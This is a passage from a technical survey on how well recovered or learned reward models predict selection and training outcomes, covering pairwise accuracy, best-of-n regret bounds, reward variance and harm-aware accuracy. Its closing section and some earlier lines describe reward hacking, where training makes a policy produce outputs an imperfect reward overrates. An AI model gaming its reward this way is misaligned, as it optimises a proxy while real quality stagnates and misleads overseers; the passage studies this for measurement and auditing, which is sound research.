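The policy trained on r̂ achieved 94% of the gain in r*, (4.41 − 2.15)/(4.55 − 2.15), but closed only about half of the gap in divergence, which measures how much two policies' output probabilities differ. Direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on the same kind of pairs without fitting a separate reward, did better on every measure. An auditor who only wanted a copy of the model would therefore not need r̂. The advantage of having r̂ is that an auditor can examine its parts, as Beigi and colleagues did to find signs of reward hacking.

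Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, make retraining their main test of fidelity. Their method, Obj-Disco, doesn't use IRL. It starts with the scores from r* and explains them as a weighted sum of objectives in plain language, such as longer answers or clearer advice. One language model reads outputs from several stages of training and proposes objectives, and another scores outputs against them. The method keeps the objectives that best account for what is still unexplained. The weighted sum then serves as r̂, and its score is

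Model-Fit = (average r* of the policy trained on r̂) / (average r* of the policy trained on r*)

Obj-Disco's Model-Fit exceeded 0.90 in all the main experiments, which used models of 4 and 8 billion parameters. Unlike pairwise accuracy, Model-Fit takes into account the outputs the new policy produces, including kinds that no test pair covered. However, it depends on where r* has its zero, which is a serious weakness. In Beigi and colleagues' comparison, the policy trained on r̂ would have a Model-Fit of 4.41/4.55 = 0.97, but the original model would already have 0.47. Adding 10 to every reward would change these values to 0.99 and 0.84 without altering any policy. The share of the gain, 94%, would stay the same and is easier to interpret.

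Human evaluation gave more modest results. Chen and colleagues showed participants an answer from the policy trained on r* and asked which of four other answers was most like it. Participants chose the Obj-Disco policy's answer 35.6% of the time and the untrained model's 20.6%, where guessing would give 25% each. In a separate case study, the reward was meant to promote helpfulness but also encouraged some bad behaviour, such as more permissive answers about illegal acts. Obj-Disco identified a misaligned objective in 20 of 34 runs, more than any alternative the researchers tried, but a single run could easily have missed the problem.

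### How far the results extend

For toxicity and for five general reward models, IRL recovered enough of the reward order to train policies that earn nearly as much reference reward, or produce nearly as little toxic text, as the originals. There is much less evidence about the sizes of reward differences, which only Patel and colleagues measured. Their best distance was 0.628 on a scale from 0 to 2. None of the three IRL studies reports accuracy on pairs known to come from a single model, a test that would rule out recognition of the source model.

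The toxicity experiments are also an easy case because insults and swear words appear in the text, where a classifier can learn to spot them without any information about how a model was trained. A reward for factual accuracy or for agreeing with the user would be harder to infer from the outputs. The largest policy in the IRL studies had about 8 billion parameters, far fewer than current commercial models.

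Every auditor in these experiments had the exact model from which reinforcement learning began, and a single reward explained the difference between that model and the trained one. Commercial developers usually combine several rewards and stages of training, and they may not release the intermediate models. Obj-Disco also needs the reward scores and a series of checkpoints from training. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this may be infeasible for closed models, whose rewards an outside auditor would most want to recover.

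## What a score guarantees when the reward selects outputs

Best-of-n selection keeps the highest-scoring of n outputs and leaves the policy unchanged, so it can fail only by keeping an output that r* ranks below another of the n.

With perfect pairwise accuracy, best-of-n always selects the best of the n outputs, because the selection depends only on the order of the scores. Razin and colleagues therefore describe a perfectly accurate reward as always optimal for best-of-n. The policy may still be capable of better outputs that it didn't happen to produce.

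The result requires an accuracy of 1 on every pair the policy can produce, which no finite test can establish. If r̂ orders all of 500 independent test pairs correctly, its true error rate could be as high as 0.6%, at the 95% confidence level. In best-of-16, the best output is in 15 pairs. If r̂ misorders 0.6% of those pairs too, it could rank another output above the best one for up to 9% of prompts.

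### When the errors are random noise

When accuracy is below 1, the loss depends on which pairs r̂ gets wrong. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) analyse the case where r̂ equals r* plus independent noise, and r* and the noise are both normally distributed. They write accuracy as an integral and solve it numerically, but it also has a simple closed form.

Let s be the standard deviation of r* among a policy's outputs for one prompt, and t the standard deviation of the noise. For two random outputs, the difference in r* has standard deviation √2 s and the difference in noise has standard deviation √2 t. Dividing each difference by its standard deviation gives two independent standard normal numbers. If we plot them as the coordinates of a point in a plane, every direction from the origin is equally likely.

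The true difference is zero along one line through the origin, and the recovered difference is zero along another. The angle θ between the lines satisfies tan θ = t/s. r̂ orders the pair wrongly when the point falls in either of the two opposite wedges between the lines, which together cover 2θ of the full 2π. Therefore

accuracy = 1 − θ/π = 1 − arctan(t/s)/π

If an output's r̂ is c points above average, its r* is on average only c × s²/(s² + t²) points above average. The rest is noise. This fraction equals cos²θ, so

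share of the apparent gain that is real = cos²( π(1 − accuracy) )

A user may care more about what fraction of the gain from selecting by r* is achieved by selecting with r̂. Let m be the expected maximum of n standard normal numbers. Selecting by r* gains m × s. Selecting by r̂ appears to gain m × √(s² + t²), but the real gain, measured by r*, is m × s²/√(s² + t²). The fraction achieved is therefore cos θ, whatever n is.

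| Pairwise accuracy | Noise s.d. ÷ reward s.d. | Share of apparent gain that is real | Share of achievable gain captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 3.08 | 10% | 31% |
| 0.65 | 1.96 | 21% | 45% |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 50% | 71% |
| 0.85 | 0.51 | 79% | 89% |
| 0.90 | 0.32 | 90% | 95% |
| 0.96 | 0.13 | 98% | 99% |

For example, suppose s and t are both 1 and n is 16, so m is 1.77. The selected output appears to be 2.50 points above average but is actually 1.25 points above. Selecting by r* would have given an output 1.77 points above average.

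The third column assumes that r̂ and r* have the same units. If we multiplied every r̂ in this example by 0.5, accuracy and selections would stay the same, but the apparent gain would shrink to 1.25 and match the real gain. The last column doesn't depend on scale. Both columns require accuracy measured against r*, on pairs from the policy that supplies the n outputs. Agreement with noisy human votes would understate this accuracy.

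### A check against real selections

In this model, cos θ is also the correlation between r̂ and r* among outputs for the same prompt, so the share of the achievable gain captured should be close to that correlation. We can check this against the results in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026). In that study, five language models scored four answers to each of about 500 prompts, and stored quality scores served as r*.

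| Judge | Correlation over all answers | Correlation within prompts | Share of achievable gain captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

For every judge, the captured share is within six percentage points of the within-prompt correlation. The correlation over all answers is higher because, like pooled AUROC, it also increases when a judge recognises easy prompts.

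Accuracy can be misleading here if it leaves out ties. In a larger test with 5,000 prompts, GPT-5 agreed with r* on 67.6% of the pairs that neither scored as ties. The formula gives 53% of the achievable gain for that accuracy, but GPT-5 captured only 21.0%. It picked the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same score in 66.5% of pairs. With half credit for ties, its accuracy was 55.2%, for which the formula gives 16%, much closer to the actual 21.0%.

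Most of these answers came from different models or from one model with different instructions. Landesberg also ran a pilot with several answers from a single model, as is usual in best-of-n, and the judge captured 2.2% of the achievable gain. That figure is very uncertain because the pilot had only 24 prompts.

### When a few errors are very large

The normal model assumes that very large errors are extremely rare. Suppose instead that r̂ equals r* except on a random 1% of outputs, where it adds 100 points. About 2% of pairs contain exactly one such output, and r̂ misorders half of those pairs, so its accuracy is 0.99. With normal noise, a reward function with that accuracy would capture more than 99.9% of the achievable gain for any n.

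Here the result depends heavily on n. If r* is normal, best-of-4 captures 96% of the achievable gain and best-of-100 captures 44%. A sample of 100 has a 63% chance of containing at least one inflated output, and when it does, r̂ always selects an inflated output. Heavy-tailed noise, in which large errors are more common than under a normal distribution, can also make the highest scores reflect large errors more than good outputs.

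The result is worse if the errors depend on the output. Suppose the inflated 1% are padded answers whose true reward is 2 standard deviations below average. Accuracy is still 0.98, but best-of-100 now selects outputs that average 0.35 standard deviations below the mean, which is worse than choosing at random. Wen and colleagues also found reward models that departed from the normal prediction in their best-of-n experiments, and they suggest that other kinds of error were responsible.

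Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, state a relation that helps explain this. Let e be the error r̂ − r* for each candidate. The selected candidate's r̂ is at least as high as the best candidate's, so

r*(best) − r*(selected) ≤ e(selected) − e(best)

An error shared by all candidates doesn't change which one is selected, but a large positive error on one candidate can cause a much worse one to be selected. A larger pool has more chances to contain such an error. Ariq and Ahmad used a learned simulator to choose among policies for controlling simulated robots. On a walking task, the simulator's ranking had a Kendall's tau of 0.80, or a pairwise accuracy of about 0.90. The average loss rose from 0.047 to 0.083 on a normalised scale as the number of candidates grew from 8 to 32. But a larger pool doesn't always increase the loss. On a running task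 with a tau of 0.96, the loss fell from 0.0011 to 0.0001.

### The worst case

Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, asks how much a selection could lose if we know only the accuracy, A, and the number of candidates, K. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the regret is the best candidate's reward minus the selected one's, averaged over prompts. The bound is

regret ≤ (1 − A) × K(K − 1)/2, or 1 if that is smaller

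The proof is a count of misordered pairs. Each prompt has K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so the average number misordered per prompt is at most (1 − A) × K(K − 1)/2. Whenever the reward selects a candidate worse than the best one, it misorders at least the pair containing those two. There are therefore no more bad selections than misordered pairs, and each bad selection loses at most 1.

For five candidates and an accuracy of 0.96, the bound on regret is 0.04 × 10 = 0.40. A reward's regret can be arbitrarily close to this bound. Suppose the best output for each prompt has a true reward of 1 and the other four have true rewards close to 0. If r̂ swaps the top two outputs on 40% of prompts and makes no other mistakes, it misorders one of the ten pairs on each of those prompts, so its accuracy is 0.96 and its regret is almost 0.40.

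| Candidates | Pairs | Worst regret at 0.96 | Worst regret at 0.99 | Accuracy that guarantees regret of at most 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.992 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.995 |
| 8 | 28 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.998 |
| 16 | 120 | 1 | 1 | 0.9996 |

A bound of 1 is vacuous, since no selection could lose more. Accuracy of 0.96 guarantees nothing for eight or more candidates.

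The bound applies only to the outputs on which the evaluator measured accuracy, so new prompts or samples add uncertainty. The evaluator must include every pair of candidates for each prompt, except pairs tied under r*, and count ties in r̂ as errors. For rewards on another bounded scale, the evaluator multiplies the bound by the width of that scale. If r* has no upper or lower limit, there is no bound.

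When r* is numerical, taking the size of the errors into account can give a more useful guarantee. The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) finds, for each output, the largest true gap among the misordered pairs that include it, and averages these gaps over all outputs. An output with no misordered pairs counts as zero. If r̂ gives one output per prompt a unique top score, regret is at most K/2 times the MMRV. In the earlier example with five outputs, suppose r̂ swaps only A and B, whose true rewards differ by 0.02. The MMRV is (0.02 + 0.02)/5 = 0.008, so regret is at most 5/2 × 0.008 = 0.02. This bound equals the actual regret, whereas the accuracy of 0.90 would allow a regret of 1.

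### Why the average and worst cases differ so much

At an accuracy of 0.96, normally distributed noise loses less than 1% of the achievable gain, while the worst case for five candidates loses 40% of the reward scale. Random noise mostly misorders outputs with nearly equal rewards, so each error loses little. Reducing the noise makes errors both rarer and smaller, so halving a small error rate cuts the average loss to about a quarter. In the worst case, every error occurs where it loses the most reward, so halving the error rate only halves the bound on the loss.

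With two candidates, the share of the achievable gain captured depends on where the errors fall as well as on the accuracy A. If errors are equally likely for large and small gaps, the share is 2A − 1, so an accuracy of 0.806 captures 61%. With normally distributed noise, the same accuracy captures 82%. Landesberg reports 61.2% for GPT-5 at that accuracy when it compared answers directly instead of scoring them separately. But its accuracy rose from 66.3% on small gaps to 94.1% on large ones, so the true share should have been higher. The reported figure may have weighted every pair equally, regardless of gap.

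Viola found the same contrast between guarantees and typical results when reward models chose among the 32 answers to each prompt in Frick and colleagues' benchmark. Of all the statistics, only one MMRV value ruled out the largest possible loss. Yet pairwise accuracy ranked the reward models by their actual losses quite well, with a median tau-b of 0.86 over five sets of prompts, compared with 0.64 for the pooled correlation. Accuracy can therefore be a good guide for choosing between reward models even if it guarantees almost nothing about any one of them.

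### Pairwise error and squared error

Some theoretical work instead measures r̂ by its average squared error, the mean of (r̂ − r*)² over the policy's outputs. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) proves that neither measure controls the other. For example, if r̂ = 100r*, the squared error is large but no pairs are misordered.

Their example in the other direction shows that selection can be almost perfect even when accuracy is unimpressive. Suppose 10% of outputs are worth 1, the rest are worth between 0 and 0.005, and r̂ randomly adds 0.01 to each output's true value or subtracts 0.01 from it. The squared error is 0.0001, but r̂ misorders about a quarter of the pairs of poor outputs, so accuracy is about 0.80. Best-of-n still finds an excellent output whenever the sample contains one, and otherwise loses at most 0.005.

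Sriraman and Block also state that no function of pairwise error can bound the lost reward for all problems, even for a policy that often produces good outputs. They attribute this to rare outputs with very high rewards. Suppose one output in 1,000 is worth R, the others are worth between 0 and 1, and r̂ ranks the valuable one last. Accuracy is about 0.998 for any R. A sample of 1,000 includes the valuable output 63% of the time, so best-of-1,000 loses about 0.63 × R, which can be arbitrarily large.

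Pairwise error can, however, bound the win rate, which is the chance that r* ranks the selected output above a fresh random one from the same policy. Let ε be the pairwise error, or 1 − A. Best-of-n makes any output at most n times as likely as it was under the policy, so r̂ and r* disagree on at most a share nε of these comparisons. Without ties, r̂ ranks the selected output above the fresh one with probability n/(n + 1). The true win rate is therefore at least

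n/(n + 1) − nε

With ε = 0.04, this is 0.64 for best-of-4 and 0.57 for best-of-8, and by best-of-11 it is below 0.50, the value for random choice. A larger sample raises the win rate under r̂ but also increases the effect of r̂'s errors.

Sriraman and Block's remedy is to choose at random from a fixed top fraction of the sample. For example, one could draw 100 outputs and pick at random from the 25 that r̂ ranks highest. This makes any output at most four times as likely as it was before selection, and the same calculation gives a guaranteed win rate of 0.71.

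They consider the win rate more natural than average reward when the only evidence comes from comparisons. That is reasonable for ordinary chat answers, but the win rate does not measure the size of each win. In the example above, missing the output worth R would hardly change the win rate, even though that output might be the only one worth having.

### When AUROC adds anything

For outputs labelled good or bad, within-prompt AUROC measures the same thing as pairwise accuracy, but the labels allow a tighter worst-case bound. Suppose a prompt has g good outputs and b bad ones, with no ties in r̂. If r̂ selects a bad output, it has ranked that output above all g good ones, so at least g of the g × b good–bad combinations are wrong. Averaged over prompts with the same b,

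chance of selecting a bad output ≤ b × (1 − AUROC)

With 16 good and 16 bad answers and an AUROC of 0.96, the chance that the reward selects a bad answer is at most 0.64. The general bound for 32 candidates would guarantee nothing here. With one good answer and 31 bad ones, the tighter bound also guarantees nothing.

AUROC determines the exact success rate only for best-of-2. If a share p of a policy's outputs for a prompt are good, the selected output is good with probability p² + 2p(1 − p) × AUROC. For larger n, the shape of the ROC curve matters too, especially the part that partial AUROC measures.

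The shape also matters when r̂ accepts or rejects outputs at a cut-off. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses a system that picks randomly among accepted outputs and fails if it accepts none. Let τ now be the true positive rate, f the false positive rate, and a = τp + f(1 − p) the chance of accepting any one output. Then

chance of success = (τp / a) × ( 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ )

As n grows, success approaches a ceiling of τp/a, the share of accepted outputs that are good. The table compares two cut-offs when 20% of outputs are good:

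| Cut-off | Good accepted | Bad accepted | Success, n = 4 | Success, n = 16 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 80% | 10% | 44% | 66% | 67% |
| Strict | 50% | 1% | 34% | 78% | 93% |

The lenient cut-off is better with four samples and the strict one with sixteen. Both cut-offs could be points on the same ROC curve, so AUROC can't show which to use. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) similarly finds that a sampling method's shortfall depends on both the ROC curve and the generator's coverage, or how well its samples include good outputs.

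Neither pooled nor pair-difference AUROC adds anything for best-of-n, because both depend on comparisons across prompts, which the selection never makes.

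## Whether a higher score predicts a better trained model

Unlike best-of-n selection, reinforcement learning changes the policy during training, so r̂ must score outputs that are increasingly unlike those in any test set. Experiments since 2024 only partly support the idea that the more accurate of two recovered rewards trains the better model.

### The accuracy paradox

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) reported in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that training with moderately accurate reward models produced the best language models. They trained three sizes of T5, an older language model, to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions. Separate reward models scored relevance, factuality and completeness. The researchers varied the reward models' accuracy by stopping their training at different points, from 2 steps to 5,730.

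They then trained policies on these rewards with proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO, a policy-gradient method, samples outputs from the current policy and adjusts it so that outputs with above-average reward become more likely. Each run stopped if the policy drifted too far from its starting point. For all three criteria and all three sizes of T5, the best policy came from a reward of intermediate accuracy. Chen and colleagues suggest that very accurate rewards lead to overfitting, but they did not test this.

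The design leaves some doubt about the result. Three other reward models judged the trained policies, with accuracies of 69.6% for relevance, 77.8% for factuality and 70.9% for completeness. They were hardly more accurate than the best rewards used in training, which reached 69%, 77% and 70%. The tested rewards also covered a narrow range of accuracies, from 64% to 77% for factuality. The reward at the bottom of that range had probably learned very little, since the shortest training run lasted two steps.

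When many runs are compared, a less accurate reward can also produce the best policy by chance. If 20 rewards were equally good for training and their policies differed only by chance, the most accurate reward would produce the best policy in one experiment out of 20 on average. A less accurate reward would do so in the other 19, which would look like a paradox. Chen and colleagues list a single random seed, and they acknowledge that they used one dataset and one reward architecture.

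### Ten reward models, each in turn the reference

Wen and colleagues ran a more controlled test. They fine-tuned ten reward models from Llama-3-instruct-8B on the same collection of preference pairs, after flipping a different share of the labels for each one. Each model then served as r* while the other nine served as r̂, which gives 90 combinations. For each combination they measured the share of the achievable gain that the policy captured, which is the rise in average r* from optimising r̂ divided by the rise from optimising r* itself. The rest is policy regret. (A stricter definition would compare the policy with the best one possible at the same amount of drift, but nobody can compute that policy for a language model.)

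The Spearman correlation between this share and accuracy on RewardBench, a public benchmark, was 0.753 for best-of-n and 0.610 for PPO. Wen and colleagues call the relation weak, which seems too harsh for 0.753, but they also found that rewards of similar accuracy could have quite different regrets. If an evaluator chooses the most accurate of the nine rewards, the resulting policy can be scored by its rank among the nine, with 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. The average score was 0.633 for best-of-n and 0.517 for PPO, while a random choice would average 0.31.

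The correlation also depended on how they measured accuracy:

| Measure of r̂ | Correlation, best-of-n | Correlation, PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, original RewardBench pairs | 0.753 | 0.610 |
| Accuracy, two newly sampled outputs per prompt | 0.635 | 0.642 |
| Accuracy, five newly sampled outputs per prompt | 0.656 | 0.671 |
| Calibration error, five newly sampled outputs per prompt | 0.173 | 0.063 |

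Five outputs per prompt did slightly better than two, even when Wen and colleagues fixed the total number of outputs, so sampling more outputs per prompt was generally better than adding prompts. When they instead fixed the number of comparisons that noisy annotators would have to make, extra outputs still helped for best-of-n but made little difference for PPO. The gains for best-of-n diminished quickly when the number of comparisons was small.

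Calibration error hardly predicted how good the trained model was, probably because it depends on the scale of r̂. Scale doesn't affect best-of-n, and the PPO runs had no drift penalty to trade off against r̂.

The rank of the test outputs under r* also mattered. Accuracy was most informative on pairs of a middling and a poor output for best-of-n, and on pairs of a very good and a middling output for PPO. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO pushes the policy further, so r̂ is used more often during training to compare good outputs with one another. A test that uses only easy pairs of good and terrible answers would miss these comparisons.

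The correlation between accuracy and PPO results fell steadily as Wen and colleagues reworded a larger share of the test prompts. Rewording had less effect on the correlation for best-of-n. Matching the subject of the test to the subject of the task improved the prediction only for best-of-n. For example, accuracy on mathematics had a correlation of 0.610 with best-of-n results on mathematics, but 0.145 with PPO results. PPO trains one policy on all the prompts at once, so training on one subject can change its answers on another.

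These correlations are imprecise. In a follow-up on the drift penalty, the same ten reward models gave a PPO correlation of 0.484 with no penalty, 0.669 with a moderate penalty and 0.627 with a larger one, compared with 0.610 in the main experiment. Random label flips are also mild errors, because they don't push a reward model toward any particular preference. When Wen and colleagues instead varied the amount of data used to train the reward models, accuracy predicted best-of-n results much less well than when they varied the reward models' base model.

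### Reward variance

Razin and colleagues offer an explanation for why an accurate reward can be a poor teacher. It concerns reward variance, which measures how widely r̂ spreads the outputs that a policy is likely to produce. If m is the average of r̂ over the policy's outputs for prompt x, then

reward variance = average of ( r̂(x, y) − m )² over outputs y sampled from the policy

The variance of the reward equals half the average squared difference between the rewards that r̂ gives to two outputs drawn independently from the policy. It depends on the policy as well as on r̂, because an output that the policy almost never produces contributes almost nothing.

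To see why variance affects training, consider a policy that keeps one adjustable number, called a logit, for each output. The probability of an output is proportional to e raised to its logit. Leaving aside any drift penalty, policy gradient changes the logit of output y at the rate

π(y | x) × ( r̂(x, y) − m )

Suppose the policy produces two outputs with equal probability and their rewards differ by 1. The better one is 0.5 above the average, so its logit rises at a rate of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the other falls at the same rate. If the rewards differ by 0.001, the rates are 0.00025. Pairwise accuracy is 1 in both cases, but the second policy starts learning a thousand times more slowly. Low reward variance makes the training objective, which is the average reward, nearly flat around the policy.

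Razin and colleagues prove that a real language model cannot quickly escape such a region. The time needed to raise the average of any reward by a fixed amount, including r*, is at least proportional to

(average reward variance at the start)^(−1/3)

Dividing every reward by 1,000 divides the variance by a million, so this minimum time grows a hundredfold. Developers could multiply the rewards back up, and they usually put rewards on a common scale before training. But a single multiplier doesn't help when r̂ is flat on some prompts and steep on others, and it also amplifies the noise in estimating the direction of improvement from a few samples.

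An accurate reward can have arbitrarily low variance. For the simple kind of policy described above, Razin and colleagues prove that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward and fast with one that misorders nearly every pair. Training with the inaccurate reward is fast if it scores one good output much higher than all the others. They also prove that rewards that train slowly and rewards that train quickly exist at almost every level of accuracy, so the result doesn't justify choosing inaccurate ones.

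They tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with another reward model, ArmoRM, as r*. They trained five rewards on different mixtures of on-policy and off-policy pairs. On-policy pairs contain outputs sampled from the policy about to be trained, and off-policy pairs contain outputs from other models, taken here from the UltraFeedback dataset. A sixth reward was a flattened copy of r*, with all scores divided by 1,000 on half of the training prompts, which keeps the outputs for each prompt in the right order.

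| Reward | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| 75% on-policy | 0.616 | 0.656 | 0.732 |
| 50% on-policy | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| 25% on-policy | 0.438 | 0.616 | 0.754 |
| 0% on-policy | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| Flattened copy of r* | 0.111 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| r* itself | 0.256 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

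The researchers first divided each reward by its standard deviation over outputs for all prompts, so a variance of 0.630 means about 63% of the spread is between outputs for the same prompt and the rest is between prompts. For r*, however, most of the spread is between prompts, and training cannot use that part.

They trained policies with RLOO, a policy-gradient method that needs less compute than PPO. Training on the flattened reward raised r* much more slowly than training on the less accurate rewards. For the first couple of epochs, training on one of the recovered rewards raised r* faster than training on r* directly. But when training continued, r* levelled off sooner with a recovered reward and could start to fall.

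After one epoch, the gain in r* had a Pearson correlation of 0.834 with reward variance and −0.507 with off-policy accuracy. An average of variance and accuracy did best, at 0.940. Three further experiments used the smaller Pythia-1B:

| Experiment | Variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy | Variance and accuracy combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.834 | −0.283 | −0.507 | 0.940 |
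| Pythia-1B | 0.409 | 0.290 | −0.070 | 0.892 |
| Pythia-1B, first fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.259 | 0.050 | −0.507 | 0.286 |
| Pythia-1B, different r* | 0.391 | 0.264 | −0.176 | 0.732 |

Variance alone predicted much less in these experiments than in the main one. The trained rewards in the third row had nearly equal variances, so variance could explain little. Each correlation was also computed from six rewards. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.834 is about 0.07 to 0.98 by the usual formula.

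The comparison between variance and accuracy depends heavily on the flattened reward. In the main experiment, variance and on-policy accuracy rank the five trained rewards in the same order, so without the flattened reward the two measures would have had the same rank correlation with the gain in r*. The experiment proves that a model can learn slowly from a perfectly accurate reward, but it does not establish that variance predicts the gain better than on-policy accuracy does among rewards fitted to data in the ordinary way.

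Reward variance might also explain the accuracy paradox. Chen and colleagues ended runs that drifted too far, and a reward that trains a model quickly has an advantage in a short run. Their most successful rewards varied more than the most accurate ones for relevance and completeness, but less for factuality. However, they measured variation over a training run rather than among outputs for one prompt.

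### Which outputs, and which policy

Off-policy accuracy was also misleading for the five trained rewards. The reward trained only on off-policy pairs was the most accurate of the five on UltraFeedback outputs, at 76.2%, and the least accurate on the policy's own outputs, at 58.7%. An evaluator with only an off-policy benchmark would have chosen it. Razin and colleagues found that training on rewards with this profile worked poorly and tended to lower r* in the end.

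Wen and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. When they measured accuracy on outputs from the policy to be trained, the correlation for PPO was 0.648, slightly above the 0.610 for the original RewardBench pairs. For best-of-n it was 0.644, lower than for the original pairs or for outputs from any of three other models. The difference may come from how each group made its rewards. Wen and colleagues' ten models were trained on the same outputs with different amounts of label noise, so a model that was better on one source of outputs was probably better on all of them. Razin and colleagues' rewards were trained on different outputs and had different strengths. Public reward models are also trained on different data, so Razin and colleagues' setup is closer to the choice most developers face.

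Even on-policy accuracy describes only the start of training. The policy's outputs improve as it learns, which may be why pairs of good outputs were the most informative for PPO.

Since reward variance depends on the policy, the best reward can differ between policies. Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models whose RewardBench scores varied widely. The last three columns show the gain in r* for three starting policies:

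| Reward model | RewardBench score | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 90.9 | 0.148 | 0.278 | 0.124 |
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 88.4 | 0.176 | 0.280 | 0.105 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 74.5 | 0.173 | 0.320 | 0.097 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 65.4 | 0.108 | 0.274 | 0.101 |

The best reward model was different for each policy, and the one with the highest benchmark score was best for only one policy. RM-Tulu-V2-8B was best for Llama-3.2-1B and worst for the instruction-tuned version of the same model. The results also depended on the training algorithm. When Razin and colleagues replaced RLOO with GRPO, another policy-gradient method, RM-Tulu-V2-8B lost its advantage on Llama-3.2-1B, and all four rewards gave gains between 0.274 and 0.290.

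Malik and colleagues found a related effect with PPO. Scores on RewardBench 2 were closely related to best-of-n results, but PPO training could go badly even with a high-scoring reward model if the reward model and the policy came from different families of base models. A developer who picks a reward model from the top of a public ranking is therefore not accounting for whether it matches their policy's model family.

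### Errors that do no harm

Pairwise accuracy counts every misordered pair equally. Shang and colleagues used the same kind of analysis as Razin and colleagues to sort errors by their effect on training. The rate at which a logit changes, π(y | x) × (r̂(x, y) − m), explains most of the categories.

| Error in r̂ | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| A bad output gets the highest score | Harmful: the policy can learn to produce it |
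| A bad but common output gets a middling score | Harmful: the policy can get stuck on it |
| An output gets a wrong score that is still below the policy's average | Usually benign: its probability falls anyway |
| A very rare output gets a wrong score | Benign: it has almost no influence |
| A mediocre but common output gets a low score | Can be beneficial: the policy moves on to better ones |

The last row is surprising. Suppose r* gives the best answer 1, a mediocre answer 0.8 and many bad answers −1. The policy starts with probability 0.01 on the best answer, 0.30 on the mediocre one and 0.69 spread over the bad ones, so its average reward is −0.44. Under r*, the best answer's logit grows at a rate of 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014, and the mediocre answer's at 0.30 × 1.24 = 0.372. Because its logit grows 26 times as fast, the mediocre answer ends up with nearly all the probability. The reward variance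 is then close to zero, and learning stalls.

If r̂ instead gives the mediocre answer −1, the same as the bad ones, the average reward becomes −0.98. The best answer's logit then grows at 0.01 × 1.98 = 0.020, and the mediocre answer's logit shrinks slightly. This r̂ has a lower pairwise accuracy than r*, since it no longer ranks the mediocre answer above the bad ones, but training on it leads straight to the best answer. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the best answer is rare enough at the start. Their main proof assumes that learning one answer has no direct effect on the logits of the others. If the mediocre answer resembles the best one, learning it first can help the model learn the best one, and may add little training time.

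The same pattern appeared in a real language model, Qwen3-1.7B, which had to satisfy two constraints in each answer, such as starting with a verb. When one constraint was much easier for the model at the start of training, giving half a point for each could leave it satisfying only the easy one, while giving a point only for satisfying both could teach it both. When the two constraints were about equally easy, both schemes tended to work.

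For evaluation, Shang and colleagues propose harm-aware accuracy. A test example has one preferred output y⁺ and one or more rejected outputs, and it counts as correct if

highest r̂ among the rejected outputs < the larger of r̂(x, y⁺) and m

where m is again the average of r̂ over the policy's outputs, estimated from samples. Suppose m is 3. If the preferred output scores 1 and the rejected one scores 2, ordinary accuracy counts an error and harm-aware accuracy forgives it, because the policy will move away from both. If the scores are 4 and 5, both measures count an error. A weighted version gives more weight to examples whose outputs are likely under the policy.

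Harm-aware accuracy needs suitable test outputs. If they come from a much weaker model than the policy, r̂ may score nearly all of them below m, and the measure then penalizes almost no mistakes.

Shang and colleagues trained four language models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, with each of 13 reward models and used ArmoRM as r*. Harm-aware accuracy usually had a higher correlation with the gain in r* than ordinary accuracy did. Choosing the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy also tended to produce a gain closer to that of the best of the 13 than choosing by ordinary accuracy did. Weighting by probability did not consistently help.

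The improvement was modest. All the correlations stayed below 0.4, and some were negative. With 13 reward models, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.4 runs from about −0.2 to 0.8, so even the best results are compatible with no relation. Shang and colleagues suggest that a better measure is hard to find because rankings contain little information about r* and because benchmarks often lack the prompts and outputs that matter in training. In their experiments, accuracy on RewardBench 2 was a much weaker predictor of the results than accuracy on the training prompts.

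### Reward hacking and the case for accuracy

Accuracy still matters, mainly because it protects against reward hacking, in which training makes outputs that r̂ overrates more common, so that r̂ keeps rising while r* stagnates or falls. An accurate reward overrates fewer outputs. A short training run can hide the difference between an accurate reward and a flawed one, because the flawed one may raise r* quickly before the policy starts producing the outputs it overrates.

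Among the public reward models that Razin and colleagues tested, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every starting policy and the lowest on-policy accuracy. Training Llama-3.2-3B with RM-Gemma-2B raised that reward model's score by 0.870 but r* by only 0.243. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B had higher on-policy accuracy (76.3%, compared with 67.4% for RM-Gemma-2B), and training the same policy with it raised its score by 0.418 and r* by 0.272. High variance made the policy learn fast, but much of what it learned did not increase r*.

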